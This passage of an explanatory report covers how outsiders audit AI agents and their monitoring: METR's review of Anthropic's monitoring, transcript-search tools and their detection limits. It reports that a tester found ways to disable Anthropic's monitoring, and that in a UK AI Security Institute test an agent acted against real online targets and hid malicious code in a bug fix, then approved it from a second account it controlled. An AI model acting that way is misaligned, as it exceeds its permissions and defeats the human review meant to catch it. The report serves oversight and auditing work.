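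METR tries to mark each place where a conclusion depends on evidence the public cannot see, so that readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. The larger limit is that in 2025 all three forms of evidence reached METR through Anthropic, and none let METR search the monitoring logs itself. Such reviewers can find flaws in an argument, ask awkward questions and use the unredacted text to judge whether a redaction hides something important. But they are poorly placed to discover an incident that nobody at the company has noticed or mentioned.

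Direct testing is better for that purpose. ai.rud.is reports that a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The public Risk Report omits the details of the simplest ways to disable the monitoring, to keep them out of search results and future models' training data. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy makes outside testers more important, because other readers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are.

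In a different test, the UK government's AI Security Institute held transcripts that Anthropic had not reviewed when it published its report. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models in July 2026, with normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed. In ten runs, a model took action against real targets online. In the most serious attempt, an agent hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix, then approved the change from a second account it also controlled. A log of approvals would have shown two different accounts, just as it does when a colleague approves a change.

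### Searching more transcripts than anyone can read

After Anthropic discovered the fault in its filters, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts it had kept of the contractors' chats. The search flagged 62 transcripts, not counting authorised attempts to provoke the models, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

How reassuring this is depends on the classifier's detection rate. If it detects a share d of harmful transcripts, the chance that it misses all of k such transcripts is (1 − d)ᵏ. Even at a rate of 50%, it would miss all five of a set of five harmful transcripts about 3% of the time, so a clean result would be good evidence that there were no more than a handful. But this assumes that the misses are independent. If one person had written all five in a style that the classifier could not detect, it could easily have missed every one.

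Two tools make such searches easier to run and repeat. In Docent, from the research lab Transluce, a reviewer describes a behaviour in ordinary words and a language model searches each transcript for it. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect Scout runs "scanners" over transcripts. Some scanners ask a language model a question, and others match patterns in the text. A supervisor could use either tool to find every run in which an agent retried a blocked payment, without guessing the exact wording.

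No single accuracy figure can cover all such searches, because accuracy depends on the model, the question and the transcripts. In the Hearsay tests, for example, the model that was best at naming faults still missed about half of the altered records. A reviewer therefore has to measure accuracy for each search.

Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts works for common problems but not for rare ones. Even if a sample of 300 contained no harmful exchanges, more than a million of the contractors' 133 million exchanges could still be harmful. Planting known examples, written in varied styles, works better for rare behaviour.

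### Which role do these tools serve best?

Operators have the most complete tools. They can see the agent's request and refuse it without needing a record. Supervisors get many figures on adoption and cost but have to produce their own on errors and missed errors. The logs often contain the data for this, so what remains is mainly the work of compiling it.

Auditors depend most on other people for information. An auditor could not fully check refund R-1047 using only a vendor's records. If Osei approved the payment inside the agent's own software, telemetry like Codex's could show when, but it would miss an approval given in a separate chat program. The transcript might contain the returns policy that the agent read, but would identify it as version 7 only if the document carried that number. The payment company would still have to confirm the payment, even if the tool's reply indicated that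 it had gone through. The auditor would have to ask the team that runs the agent for the agent's standing instructions and the version of rule REF-3 in force that day.

Products from the largest vendors still record more than many alternatives, since none of the 16 agent frameworks in Dai and colleagues' search kept a record that an outsider could check independently. Before relying on a product, a customer can find out how far it falls short by staging one refund, waiting until day 31, and asking its auditor to reconstruct the decision without contacting the team that runs the agent.
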